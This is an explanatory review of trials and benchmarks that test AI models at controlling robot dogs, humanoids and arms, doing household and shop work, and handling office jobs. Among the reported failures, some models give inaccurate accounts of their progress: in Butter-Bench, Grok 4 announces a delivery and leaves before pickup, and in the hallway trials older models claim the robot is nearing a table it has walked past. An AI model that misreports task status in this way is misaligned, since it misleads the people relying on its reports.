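### The layers of control

A robot dog's software has roughly three layers. The lowest is the control policy, which keeps the robot on its feet by reading the angles of its joints and the tilt of its body and adjusting the motors. The policy has to coordinate 12 joints on the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree used in several of these trials. The middle layer is movement commands such as "walk forward slowly" or "turn left", which a person can give with a joystick. The top layer is planning, which includes deciding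 which room to search, what to do about a locked door, and when the job is finished.

Language models are far too slow for the lowest layer, which controls the motors. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that controlling a legged robot's motors in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Even without reasoning first, current models produced one every few seconds, which is at least 200 times too slow. Delay matters much less in planning. If something else is keeping the robot upright, the robot can stand in a corridor for ten seconds while a model chooses a door.

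Researchers first used language models as planners. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. SayCan's language model could work out that a robot cleaning up a spill should get a rag and go to the spill, but other software had to produce the robot's movements.

Policies for the lowest layer are widely available for commercial robot dogs. A human operator relies on one, so a robot-dog test can reasonably let an AI system use one too.

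### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the best-documented trial, which began in August 2025. The company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much experience of robots, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet. Each had a day to get an off-the-shelf robot dog to bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass.

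The teams started with the manufacturer's handheld controller to get a feel for the robot. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for steering it to the ball. Finally, they had to write a program that would make the robot find and fetch the ball without anyone steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. By the end of the day, its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but neither team's robot brought the ball back by itself.

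Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to connect, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, discarded the easiest method, and still had no connection at lunch. The organizers eventually gave them a hint, so the measured gap between the teams probably understates Claude's help.

That help had some drawbacks. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects, and took longer to write a steering program, though the result was easier to use. The team also told its robot to walk at one meter per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five meters away. An organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. The team trained its detector to look for a green ball, but the detector stopped working when somebody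 put the ball on green grass.

The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't precisely measure how much Claude helps. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had lost a familiar tool. Phase one measured how much an AI model helps people, whereas the robot-dog test requires the model to work without them. Anthropic had checked beforehand whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone. It couldn't, and it got stuck connecting to the robot.

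In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported on a second phase, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked without a team. The researchers ran three trials on five of the tasks: connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar, writing a steering program, tracking the robot's position, and detecting the ball.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 alone | Team with Claude (2025) | Team without Claude (2025) |
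|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 9 min 35 s | 181 min | 361 min |
| All five tasks | 12 min 7 s | 264 min | Did not complete all five |
| Lines of code written | 1,045 | 10,309 | 1,136 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude on the four shared tasks, and about 38 times as fast as the other team. Its times varied little between trials. It made a poor choice in using an outdated algorithm to detect the ball, but it still got the detector working.

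These ratios partly reflect the slowness of the teams, which were both made up of robotics novices. An engineer who already knew the robot would have connected to it much sooner. The comparison with Opus 4.1 is more impressive, because in less than a year Anthropic's models went from failing to connect to finishing the whole list in minutes. Ilie and colleagues say the company had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. If so, the result fits the robot-dog test's condition that nobody has trained the system for the robot.

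The researcher still had to plug a laptop into the robot, type the first prompt, and approve the model's commands and each move to the next task. None of this told Opus 4.7 how to solve anything, though a person who approves commands can also block bad ones. The researcher also drove the robot with the steering program that Opus 4.7 had written, to confirm that the program could be used to retrieve the ball.

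### Why the ball was harder than the sensors

Opus 4.7 failed to bring the ball back autonomously. It got the robot behind the ball and in position to knock it toward the grass, but it controlled the pushes too poorly to succeed. The human teams had also failed to program this behavior, though people had nudged the ball back with the handheld controller after some practice.

When a model is trying to connect to a camera, nothing important changes while it thinks. If a command fails, the model can read the error message and try another. A ball, however, moves with every push and may keep rolling afterward. The operator has to notice when it goes off course, work out how the error relates to the last push, judge where the ball is now, and adjust the next push. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action feeds into the next. People get good at this after a few mistakes,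 but writing a program to do it requires deciding in advance how the robot should respond to each kind of error.

One Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that made the robot fetch the ball, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and more supporting software. That is plausible, but a system that needs engineers to build extra software for the task has not passed the robot-dog test.

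### What changes when the model gets different controls

Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies on several robot bodies, including a simulated Go2, a simulated humanoid, a simulated arm and a real Go2. They also varied the interface through which the model controlled the body. With direct control, the model chose the motor forces or similar low-level actions at every step. With programmatic control, it wrote a Python program to choose them. It could also train its own control policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, or give commands to a policy that somebody had already trained.

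The Embody benchmark suite combines the results into one normalized score, which excludes the navigation tasks described below. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, at 0.389, and Claude Opus 4 scored lowest, at 0.115. The scores have no human baseline, so they only compare models with one another.

Models did worst when they had to move the joints themselves, even though the researchers paused the simulation while each model thought. Opus 4.6 could keep the simulated Go2 balanced this way but couldn't make it stand up. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each did better by writing a program, and all three balanced the robot for nearly two seconds, about as long as the trial required. But when the robot could start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. No model got the humanoid up from the floor. Berman and colleagues conclude that current models can't control humanoids without a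 pretrained policy, though some models could write or train a robot dog controller that worked in simple conditions.

A pretrained policy handled the walking, so the models could attempt eleven navigation tasks on the simulated Go2. They received images from a forward-facing camera and sent commands to move forward, move sideways or turn. Mythos Preview averaged 54 out of 100 at its best setting, and Opus 4.6 about 40. The models could complete simple searches but not tasks that required keeping track of their position for long. One task gave the model a map of an L-shaped hallway and made it submit every command before the robot moved. Mythos Preview learned this after one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even once after twenty practice runs.

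Giving the models a compass reading helped in every configuration tested, while coloring the picture to show distances helped little. The models seem to have mainly needed help with orientation, and the study's trials with a real Go2 also suggested this. The researchers placed the robot about 25 feet from an overturned table marked with a blue X, facing away from it. Many models found the table but stopped too far away, and older ones walked the robot past it while their output indicated that the robot was getting closer. Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. Opus 4.6 judged that a trash can was safely off to the left, walked the robot into it, and dragged the can a couple of meters.

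No model got the robot all the way around the office hallways, whatever harness the researchers tried. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, and others turned too far and went back the way they had come. These runs were informal, but finding a glove in an office building and bringing it to the front desk requires the same ability to navigate hallways.

Researchers outside Anthropic had similar problems. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) reports 31 episodes in which a general model steered a real Go2 using a single camera and a few basic movements. The model could follow conditional instructions, recognized the right person by their white shoes, and completed some routes back to the start. But it had no information about the position of the robot's body, so it sometimes turned too early and wedged the robot's rear in a doorway. After a turn, it received the angle it had requested,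 not the angle the robot had actually turned, so it could end up following the wrong heading. Better sensors could have fixed some of this. The episodes also treated objects as picked up without requiring the robot to pick them up.

### Picking things up

A glove-fetching robot also has to grasp the glove. In Berman and colleagues' simulated kitchen, models that directed an arm movement by movement completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of tasks. They did far better when supervising a vision-language-action model, a policy trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. On familiar tasks, though, the policy did better alone, because the supervising models overrode it when it was right. On three new tasks that the policy couldn't do, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. This result comes from only 36 trials, but it suggests that a general model adds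 most when a task is unfamiliar, as the tasks in the robot-dog test must be.

GPT-6 Astra, released two months after the study, can position a gripper much better. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a test by RoboCurve in which Astra controlled two real robot arms. Astra specified where each gripper should go, and conventional software worked out the joint movements. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 of 20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But it fit a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 attempts. It often carried the piece to the right place but failed in the last few millimeters.

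In an experiment that circulated on social media, someone also tried to make a simulated robot dog, a Unitree Go1, walk by having Astra set its joint positions 50 times per second of simulated time. The 250 calls to the model produced about five seconds of walking. The simulation had to pause for each answer, which a real robot can't do halfway through a step.

Researchers disagree about whether models like Astra will take over the lower layers. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might handle both reasoning and movement well. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on a robot. Shen thought the robot would need a smaller model on board in case its internet connection failed. This disagreement matters less for the robot-dog test, because the system can leave the walking to the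 robot's own software. Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller still keeps the robot balanced in a humanoid benchmark from November 2026.

### Company demonstrations

The most widely seen robot-dog trial of 2026 appears in a video of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. According to IBTimes Australia's *Boston Dynamics Spot Robot Masters To-Do List with Google Gemini AI*, Spot reads a handwritten to-do list on a whiteboard, puts shoes on a rack, throws away cans, puts clothes in a laundry basket and checks a mousetrap. This was a company demonstration in a controlled setting, not an independent trial.

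Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialized for reasoning about the physical world, did the planning. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* explains that engineers gave it a fixed set of tools for going to a place, taking a picture, identifying an object, grasping it and putting it down. To deal with the shoes, the model requested a picture, found the shoes in it and called the pickup tool. Spot's existing software handled the walking, navigating and grasping, then reported either success or the cause of failure, such as a full gripper.

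The model didn't know the chores before the demonstration, which made the demonstration a better test of planning. But the engineers had already rewritten the tool descriptions until they got the behavior they wanted. In one description, they specified which camera to use on arrival and noted that the front cameras were too low to show raised surfaces. A system taking the robot-dog test would have to work that out from the manual or by trial and error. Neither source gives a success rate.

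Google released a successor in July. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) show it directing Spot to fetch a popcorn snack on a spoken or written command, again with other software moving the robot. They also tested how well the model could judge a task's progress from video. It picked the correct one of five levels of completion 57.4 percent of the time, which was better than the competing models they tested. But a robot that misjudges its progress this often may stop early or repeat finished work.

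A demonstration at Tsinghua University in Beijing came closer to using unseen tasks. ifeng's *机器狗指挥人类用天平称重！清华现场演示* (2026) describes a robot dog running Unisonmind, an AI system for physical machines, unscripted before several dozen spectators. The robot followed a route sketched on a blackboard through a maze, told a person how to weigh something on a balance, and estimated how much water remained in a spectator's bottle. The article, which promotes the system as a step toward "Physical AGI", doesn't report how many tasks the robot failed. Letting spectators choose the tasks is still a good idea that a proper trial could borrow.

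A model trained for navigation can do some of this more smoothly. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by the model's developers in which a robot dog followed written directions for 21.78 meters through an exhibition hall it had not seen before, then walked backward to its starting point on command. The trial shows that the hardware is good enough for the route, but not that a general model could have found the way without navigation training.

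Outside of demonstrations, people still have to look after the robots. *Robot dogs were supposed to help humans* (Vargas, 2026) reported in October that Dimensional, which makes software for robot dogs, had advertised $20 an hour for people to walk the robots, and that the walkers might have to carry them home.

The table shows how the work was divided in the main trials.

| Trial | What the AI model did | What it left to other software |
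|---|---|---|
| Project Fetch, phase two | Wrote programs to read the sensors and send movement commands | Balance and walking |
| Berman and colleagues, direct and programmatic control | Set the motors or wrote a program to do so | Nothing on the robot, but the simulation paused for the model |
| Berman and colleagues, navigation | Planned and sent movement commands | Balance and walking |
| *Embodied Agents Take Control* | Planned and chose basic movements | Balance and walking |
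| Spot with Gemini Robotics | Planned and chose tools | Balance, walking, navigation and grasping |
| Astra on the simulated Go1 | Set the joint positions | Turning joint positions into motion, with the simulation paused |

### A robot as good as a dog

A robot-dog test could also mean testing whether a robot matches a real dog. Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about technology on January 1, 2018. He predicted that a robot that "seems as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" would arrive no earlier than 2048. He commented that this was much harder than most people imagined, and that many thought robots had already reached this level when they were nowhere near it.

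Brooks kept the date in his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026. He added no new argument, but the predictions on either side of it show what he has in mind. He expects an AI system "with an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030. For existing systems, he says, every day is a repeat of another day. He doesn't expect to live to see a robot that understands humans as well as a six-year-old does, which in his scheme means not before 2050.

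One of his reasons is therefore continuity, since a dog remembers who lives in the house, learns when they come home, and notices when something is different. The experiments give him some support. When Berman and colleagues deleted most of the earlier steps from the models' record of an arm task, performance usually stayed about the same, because the models had been relying mainly on the last few steps. A harness can store notes from one day to the next, which may help, but these trials tested robot dogs only on short tasks.

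Perception is also difficult for robots. In a 2018 essay on what remains hard for them, Brooks noted that a person may call an object red even when its pixels in a camera image don't look red. People correct for such things without thinking. He also stressed how hard it is to copy human hands, which can pull car keys out of a pocket by touch alone. That matters for a robot dog with a gripper, but not much for matching a real dog, which has no hands.

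A robotic pet would also have to get around people's homes. Brooks says no laboratory has yet demonstrated a robot that can do this in just about any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. Companies film their robots in what he calls movie sets, with wide walkways and nobody else around. He has some experience here, since one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The failed hallway loops suggest that even a tidy office is still difficult for general models.

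The weakest part of Brooks's prediction is the word "seems", because he doesn't say who decides. A lonely owner might find a robot faithful long before a dog trainer would. Brooks has had this problem with other predictions, and now makes allowances for cases where something resembles what he predicted but isn't what people had promised.

The two kinds of robot-dog test require different abilities, so passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other. Opus 4.7 more or less read a robot's manual and wrote software for its camera in minutes, which no dog could do, but every model that Berman and colleagues tried failed to get around an office hallway, which most dogs could manage. Using a robot dog well is probably much easier than matching a real dog. Fetching a glove takes an hour at most, and the system can use existing walking software, while matching a dog requires years of attention to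 particular people, and no manufacturer supplies ready-made software for that. AI could therefore use a robot dog well long before 2048, even if Brooks is right about real dogs.

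## How well do AI systems do physical work in homes, shops and factories?

Fetching a glove is one errand, while a job in a home, shop or factory consists of many and usually also involves handling objects and dealing with people. No published trial appears to have left a general AI system to work in an unfamiliar house for weeks. The closest trials cover parts of this, from one delivery in an office to a 24-hour shift in a shop, and several of the largest ran only in simulation.

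### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could deliver butter to someone in an office. The researchers used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera, lidar and no arms. The robot's software made maps, avoided obstacles and planned paths, and a person lifted the butter off its tray. The model chose from actions such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photo and sending a message. With such a simple robot, the researchers could test a model's judgment without also testing its control of an arm.

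The test had six tasks, five covering parts of the delivery and one covering all of it. Each of six models attempted every task five times. Three people also steered the robot through the tasks from a web page. They used the same tools as the models and didn't know the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Best model result | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% (three models) | 100% |
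| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% (Grok 4) | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pickup | 20% (three models) | 67% |
| Cover a long route in stages of at most four meters | 60% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% (four models) | 100% |

Of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, completing 40 percent of its attempts, while the people averaged 95 percent. These results are from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced all six, so the gap may well be smaller now.

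Many of the failures had little to do with driving. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and went back to its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could have picked the butter up, a mistake that a better arm or wheels would not have prevented. But the human operators also failed the waiting task a third of the time, which suggests that the requirement to wait wasn't obvious to everyone.

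Some of the scores are misleading. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Opus 4.1's 60 percent on the long route to luck, since the models kept choosing points in a straight line toward the target, regardless of walls, until the robot happened to drift around the corner. On the package task, Opus 4.1 suspected the right bag but got lost moving closer to check, and gave up. That counted as a failure, though checking first is usually a good habit.

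The models also misjudged what the robot could do. They tried to take it down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Later, a model trying to warn people about some stairs drove the robot off the edge while approaching to take a picture.

### Why grasping is harder than getting around

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, published a research preview of AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice runs at a task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The new scenes make the benchmark closer to the robot-dog test than a fixed scene would, though the models already know the tasks from practice.

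Laurente-Ticong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came first among nine models with 71.0 points out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The original GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 46.1, so OpenAI's models improved considerably in under three months. But the scores include partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, and there is no human score for comparison.

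The results behind the average were also uneven. All nine models got full marks for steering the humanoid around packages in a warehouse, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed every run of the piano and abacus tasks. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

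*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organization Epoch AI, explains most of this pattern. A robot can be ten centimeters off course and still get across a room, but if it is ten centimeters off when reaching for a glass, it misses the glass or knocks it over. Getting around also involves no contact forces, whereas a hand that squeezes too lightly drops the glass and one that squeezes too hard may break it. Simulators reproduce contact less reliably than open movement, so practice in simulation prepares robots less well for grasping than for walking.

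The tasks in AA-Robotics-Sim fit this explanation. Piano keys and abacus beads need only a push. A box has large flat sides, so two palms can hold it even if they are slightly out of place. A plate is harder to grasp because its edge is thin, and a shirt is harder because it changes shape as the fingers close on it. Artificial Analysis also tried a breakable dish, and seven of the nine models broke it at least once despite having the information that it was fragile. Rolling objects, such as the beach ball in Anthropic's Project Fetch, cause similar trouble even when the robot doesn't have to grasp them.

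Current models navigated a simulated warehouse well, but in the earlier Anthropic study no model got a real robot dog all the way around an office. Commercial robots that navigate mostly work in places people have mapped for them, and Rivière and Denain found little evidence of how well they would do in unfamiliar buildings.

### Sensors, resets and a world that keeps moving

How much we can learn about real houses from a trial depends partly on what the model can see and whether it can start again. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of both. Its benchmark has 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots of nine types, from single arms to humanoids and flying robots. The study tested eight agents, each a model with its harness, on 456 of the harder tasks.

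In the Standard Setting, an agent gets only what the robot's sensors would supply, such as joint positions and camera images with depth. It usually can't reset the scene after a mistake, but the simulation pauses while it computes its next action. In the Privileged Setting, the agent can read the exact state of everything in the simulator and start over any number of times. It then submits its best solution, which a separate program replays and checks.

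The agents attempted 391 tasks in both settings. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the eight agents, solved 77 percent of these with full access and 30 percent with the sensors alone. Each task has the same opening scene, time limit and rule for success in both settings, so the difference comes from the level of access, not from easier tasks.

Wang and colleagues gave Astra exact object positions and resets separately, and the resets helped more, which suggests that poor vision is not the main cause of its failures. On steps that need precision, resets helped but exact positions alone did not. Astra seems to need to try a movement, see what the contact does, and start again from the beginning. This works in a simulator, but a robot learning to hold a glass this way in a kitchen could break several.

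Three AI models also did worse when their surroundings kept changing while they thought, as happens in a real house. On 54 tasks where timing matters, Wang and colleagues compared the Standard Setting, which pauses the simulation while a model thinks, with one where the simulation kept running. Astra's total fell from 23 tasks to 17, Claude Opus 5.5's from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 15 to 5. The losses would presumably be smaller for work where timing matters less, such as sorting laundry.

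Agents usually failed at the first stage of a task. To put a tomato in a closed refrigerator, for example, the robot has to open the door, put the tomato inside and shut the door, so an agent that can't open the door gets no further. Other attempts failed later. Claude Opus 5.5 was partway through bringing in groceries when its robot fell over while carrying the milk.

Astra's overall score of 34 percent in the Standard Setting doesn't estimate the share of ordinary chores it could do, because the researchers removed tasks they judged easy and nearly all those that a related model, GPT-6 Luna, had already solved. They acknowledge that this may have made the set harder for Astra in particular. The three best agents succeeded at partly different tasks and together solved 48 percent, so current models can do some of the tasks that each agent failed.

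In a soccer task, agents that had a graphics processor and a training library used them to train their own control policies, and only those policies won. The robot-dog test forbids developers from training a system on the robot beforehand, but it would be odd to fail a system for training a policy itself during the test. That training is part of the work, much as practicing with an unfamiliar tool is part of a new employee's job.

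### Household events for robots

Most robots that do chores today run policies that people trained for those chores. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 chores for robots as the "Humanoid Olympic Games". The first tasks included opening a door with a round knob. A silver medal required cooking a sunny-side-up egg and putting it on a plate. The gold-medal tasks included unlocking a door with a key and hanging up a dress shirt after buttoning it.

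Holson expected the hardest of these 15 events to take a year or more. Within about three months, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Its robot washed windows, spread peanut butter, used a key and picked up dog poop with a plastic bag. Another company, Sunday Robotics, completed the event that involved rolling up matched socks. Holson has since published a harder set, and he now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

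Physical Intelligence's robot has no sense of touch, though he had thought some of the events would require one. It has a camera close to its fingers and judges force from how much things bend, for example when the knife presses into the bread. So lack of touch is a weaker explanation for the general models' poor grasping than it first appears.

Physical Intelligence's success depended on preparation, though. Someone steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the company trains a model on the recordings. Holson said the robot might fail with a different table, lighting and sock, and that each step toward handling new situations seems to take about ten times as much data. Rivière and Denain add that the company's robots succeeded in only about 52 percent of attempts across its Olympic tasks. An event therefore counts as achieved even if the robot fails nearly half the time. That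 is reasonable for a challenge, but a robot working as a cleaner would need to be more reliable.

Robots already do some physical work routinely, even where little failure is tolerated. Rivière and Denain graded a range of tasks in February 2026, some of which appear below.

| Task | Grade | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In production | Reliability above 99%, according to interviews with roboticists |
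| Delivering food | Pilot | Paying customers in a few areas, including deliveries by four-legged robots in the UK |
| Folding laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Done in homes absent from the training data, though often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots have done separate parts, but none has cleaned a whole kitchen |
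| Cooking a simple meal | Early research | Single skills such as grilling meat, but no pasta or salad |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person does the screwing |

The order depends more on how much the surroundings vary than on how hard people find the tasks. A warehouse can keep people out of the robot's area and arrange the shelves to suit it. In factories, the battery maker CATL claims 99 percent reliability for humanoid robots that plug connectors into battery packs. The job is delicate because the cables twist and sag, but it is the same every time. Homes differ from one another and change from day to day, such as when someone buys new pans or leaves the dishwasher almost full.

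Success rates are lower in tests that cover many tasks. Spirit AI, a Chinese startup, ranked first in January 2026 on RoboChallenge, a benchmark of 30 everyday tasks for real robots. Its model succeeded in 50.33 percent of attempts and was the only one to pass 50 percent, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). Qiu Jiefan of Zhejiang University of Technology told Xinhua that the technology was not ready for large-scale use. Han Fengtao, Spirit AI's founder, expected a wider range of service robots within two to three years.

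### General models against trained ones

The robot-dog test rules out specially trained policies unless the system trains them itself. Recent results suggest that a system can handle objects without such policies, at least in simulation. Nvidia researchers had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot in a benchmark called RoboLab-120, with no training on robot data. It succeeded 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for the best specialized model on the leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The 51.0 percent came from a separate round of testing. Two specialized models that Nvidia ran itself succeeded 36.8 and 28.0 percent of the time.

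In the mode that reached 74.8 percent, Astra cost about $36 in computing charges per completed task. A cheaper mode reached 66.3 percent at about $2 per completed task, but it took over 18 seconds for each decision, while the specialized models respond in milliseconds.

Results on a separate benchmark, RoboDojo, suggest why a general model can lead without being good at precise manipulation. Its 42 simulated tasks include some that need precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack, and some that need ordinary knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. Astra did very well on the knowledge tasks and struggled with the precision tasks, while the best specialized models did the reverse, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. Astra briefly had the highest average score, but another model might have led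 if the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks.

So the ranking depends partly on how many tasks of each kind the designers included. The same would be true of a robot-dog test. Puzzles about which object to fetch would favor a general model, while objects that are hard to handle would mostly test how well it controls the gripper.

### From a task to a shift

A job requires a series of tasks, and success rates fall quickly as the series gets longer. Robots' Last Exam, whose first results came out on November 28, 2026, tested nine models on 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. The workflows came from O*NET, the US government's classification of occupations. When the models controlled free-floating grippers and a camera they could move anywhere, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one.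 None of the models completed any when they had to use the arms and body of a simulated Astribot S1 robot, according to the Vietnamese article *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn*.

The models did much better on separate tasks that started from a prepared scene. Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80, or 57.5 percent. If a system had that chance of success at each step of a job, and the steps were independent, it would complete five in a row about 6 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real steps aren't independent and a good worker notices and corrects mistakes. But it shows that a system can be fairly good at the individual steps and still fail completely on long workflows.

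Agibot, a Chinese robot maker, ran a longer trial in autumn 2026 called "Robots Never Clock Out". Six of its G2 humanoids worked in a shop for 24 hours. Four of them completed nearly 2,000 tasks between them, and the company declared them "official employees", according to the Ukrainian site glavnoe.in.ua, relaying a report by Dexerto. That is roughly 500 tasks per robot, or one every three minutes.

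The other two robots failed. A cleaning robot had to change its route because a trash can blocked the way, and it didn't finish its task. A robot checking shelf stock fell behind, and the organizers also marked it down for lack of initiative and "enthusiasm". Slow work is a sensible reason to fail a stock checker, but the enthusiasm criterion seems intended more for publicity than for measuring performance.

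Agibot made the robots, ran the trial and judged the results. The report doesn't explain what counted as a task or how often staff stepped in, and no person worked the same shift for comparison. The trial is some evidence that the machines can keep running for a day, but weak evidence that they could replace workers in shops, where small surprises like the trash can are common.

The strongest evidence of endurance comes from narrower work. Rivière and Denain report that a system from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, succeeding 99.4 percent of the time. DYNA's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, with people taking control remotely in many unusual cases. DYNA's robots meet fewer such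 cases because towels are much alike.

### Weeks in an unfamiliar house

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes four levels of responsibility that people might give a robot. At the first level, the robot carries out a single action, such as grasping a cup. At the second it completes a task, at the third it coordinates a workflow of several tasks, and at the fourth it fills a standing role, such as looking after breakfast in a household. Most of the trials above test tasks, Robots' Last Exam tests workflows, and a trial lasting weeks in a house would test a standing role.

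A robot in such a role needs an accurate record of what is true now. Grid Robotics distinguishes between having grasped a cup and still holding it. A system that confuses the two may reach the table empty-handed and report that it has served the coffee. Over weeks, the same confusion could leave it wrong about whether the cat has eaten or the back door is locked. Short trials do little to test this kind of memory. In Butter-Bench, Sharrock and colleagues cleared the model's record between tasks and kept the lighting and obstacles the same, which made the comparison fair but removed much of the change a robot would face in a house.

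The most impressive robot demonstrations involve tasks that take a person several minutes at most, but human workers also do jobs that take hours, as Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) points out. A robot worker would also have to keep working without breaking down and be safe enough to share a house with people. It is difficult to judge from a video whether a robot can do either, or whether someone out of view is steering it.

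Robots also fail in ways that nobody thought to test for. A Fauna Robotics robot could walk on almost every surface except one very rough carpet, so its engineers bought more carpets. Some older Agility Robotics machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of place. A few weeks in several ordinary houses would probably reveal such faults, which may never appear during a trial in a prepared room.

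Small error rates also add up. A robot that did 30 chores a day would get about 100 wrong each week if it succeeded 52 percent of the time, as in Physical Intelligence's Olympic tasks, and about two if it succeeded 99 percent of the time. Two mistakes a week might be fine if they were unmatched socks, but not if one was a pan left on a lit stove.

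## How do AI systems do when they are given a job to run for weeks or months?

Even a desk job is more than a long list of tasks. A task, such as paying an invoice, has a beginning, an end and a result that someone can check. An accounts clerk pays hundreds of invoices, but also has to put them aside when the auditor needs something by noon, know which colleague can approve a late payment, and remember that one supplier tends to bill twice. If the clerk pays a duplicate bill anyway, they have to notice, recover the money and prevent a repeat. A test made of separate tasks can leave out changing priorities, working with colleagues, accumulated knowledge and responsibility for mistakes.

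Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that an AI can do a job because it can do the job's tasks. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews mostly by thinking up questions in advance. If a model became better at this, they would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording, and that would become the hard part. People often don't find out what else a job requires until a machine has taken over the obvious part, so forecasts based on that part tend to predict automation too early.

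### Finished pieces of office work

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert about seven hours on average. The model gets a request with any files it needs and produces something like a report or a spreadsheet. Experts compare the result with a professional's work. GPT-5.2 matched the professionals soon after the benchmark came out, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, according to Epoch AI.

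Newer results come from GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation by Artificial Analysis that ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Claude Opus 5 scored 1861, over 100 points more than Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Under the usual Elo formula, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis noted that Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Opus 5, so it may have been stopping too early. The ratings compare models only with one another, so they don't measure how models compare with office workers.

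The Remote Labor Index uses larger projects, and AI models do much worse on it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on the Upwork marketplace, including floor plans, animations, 3D models and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

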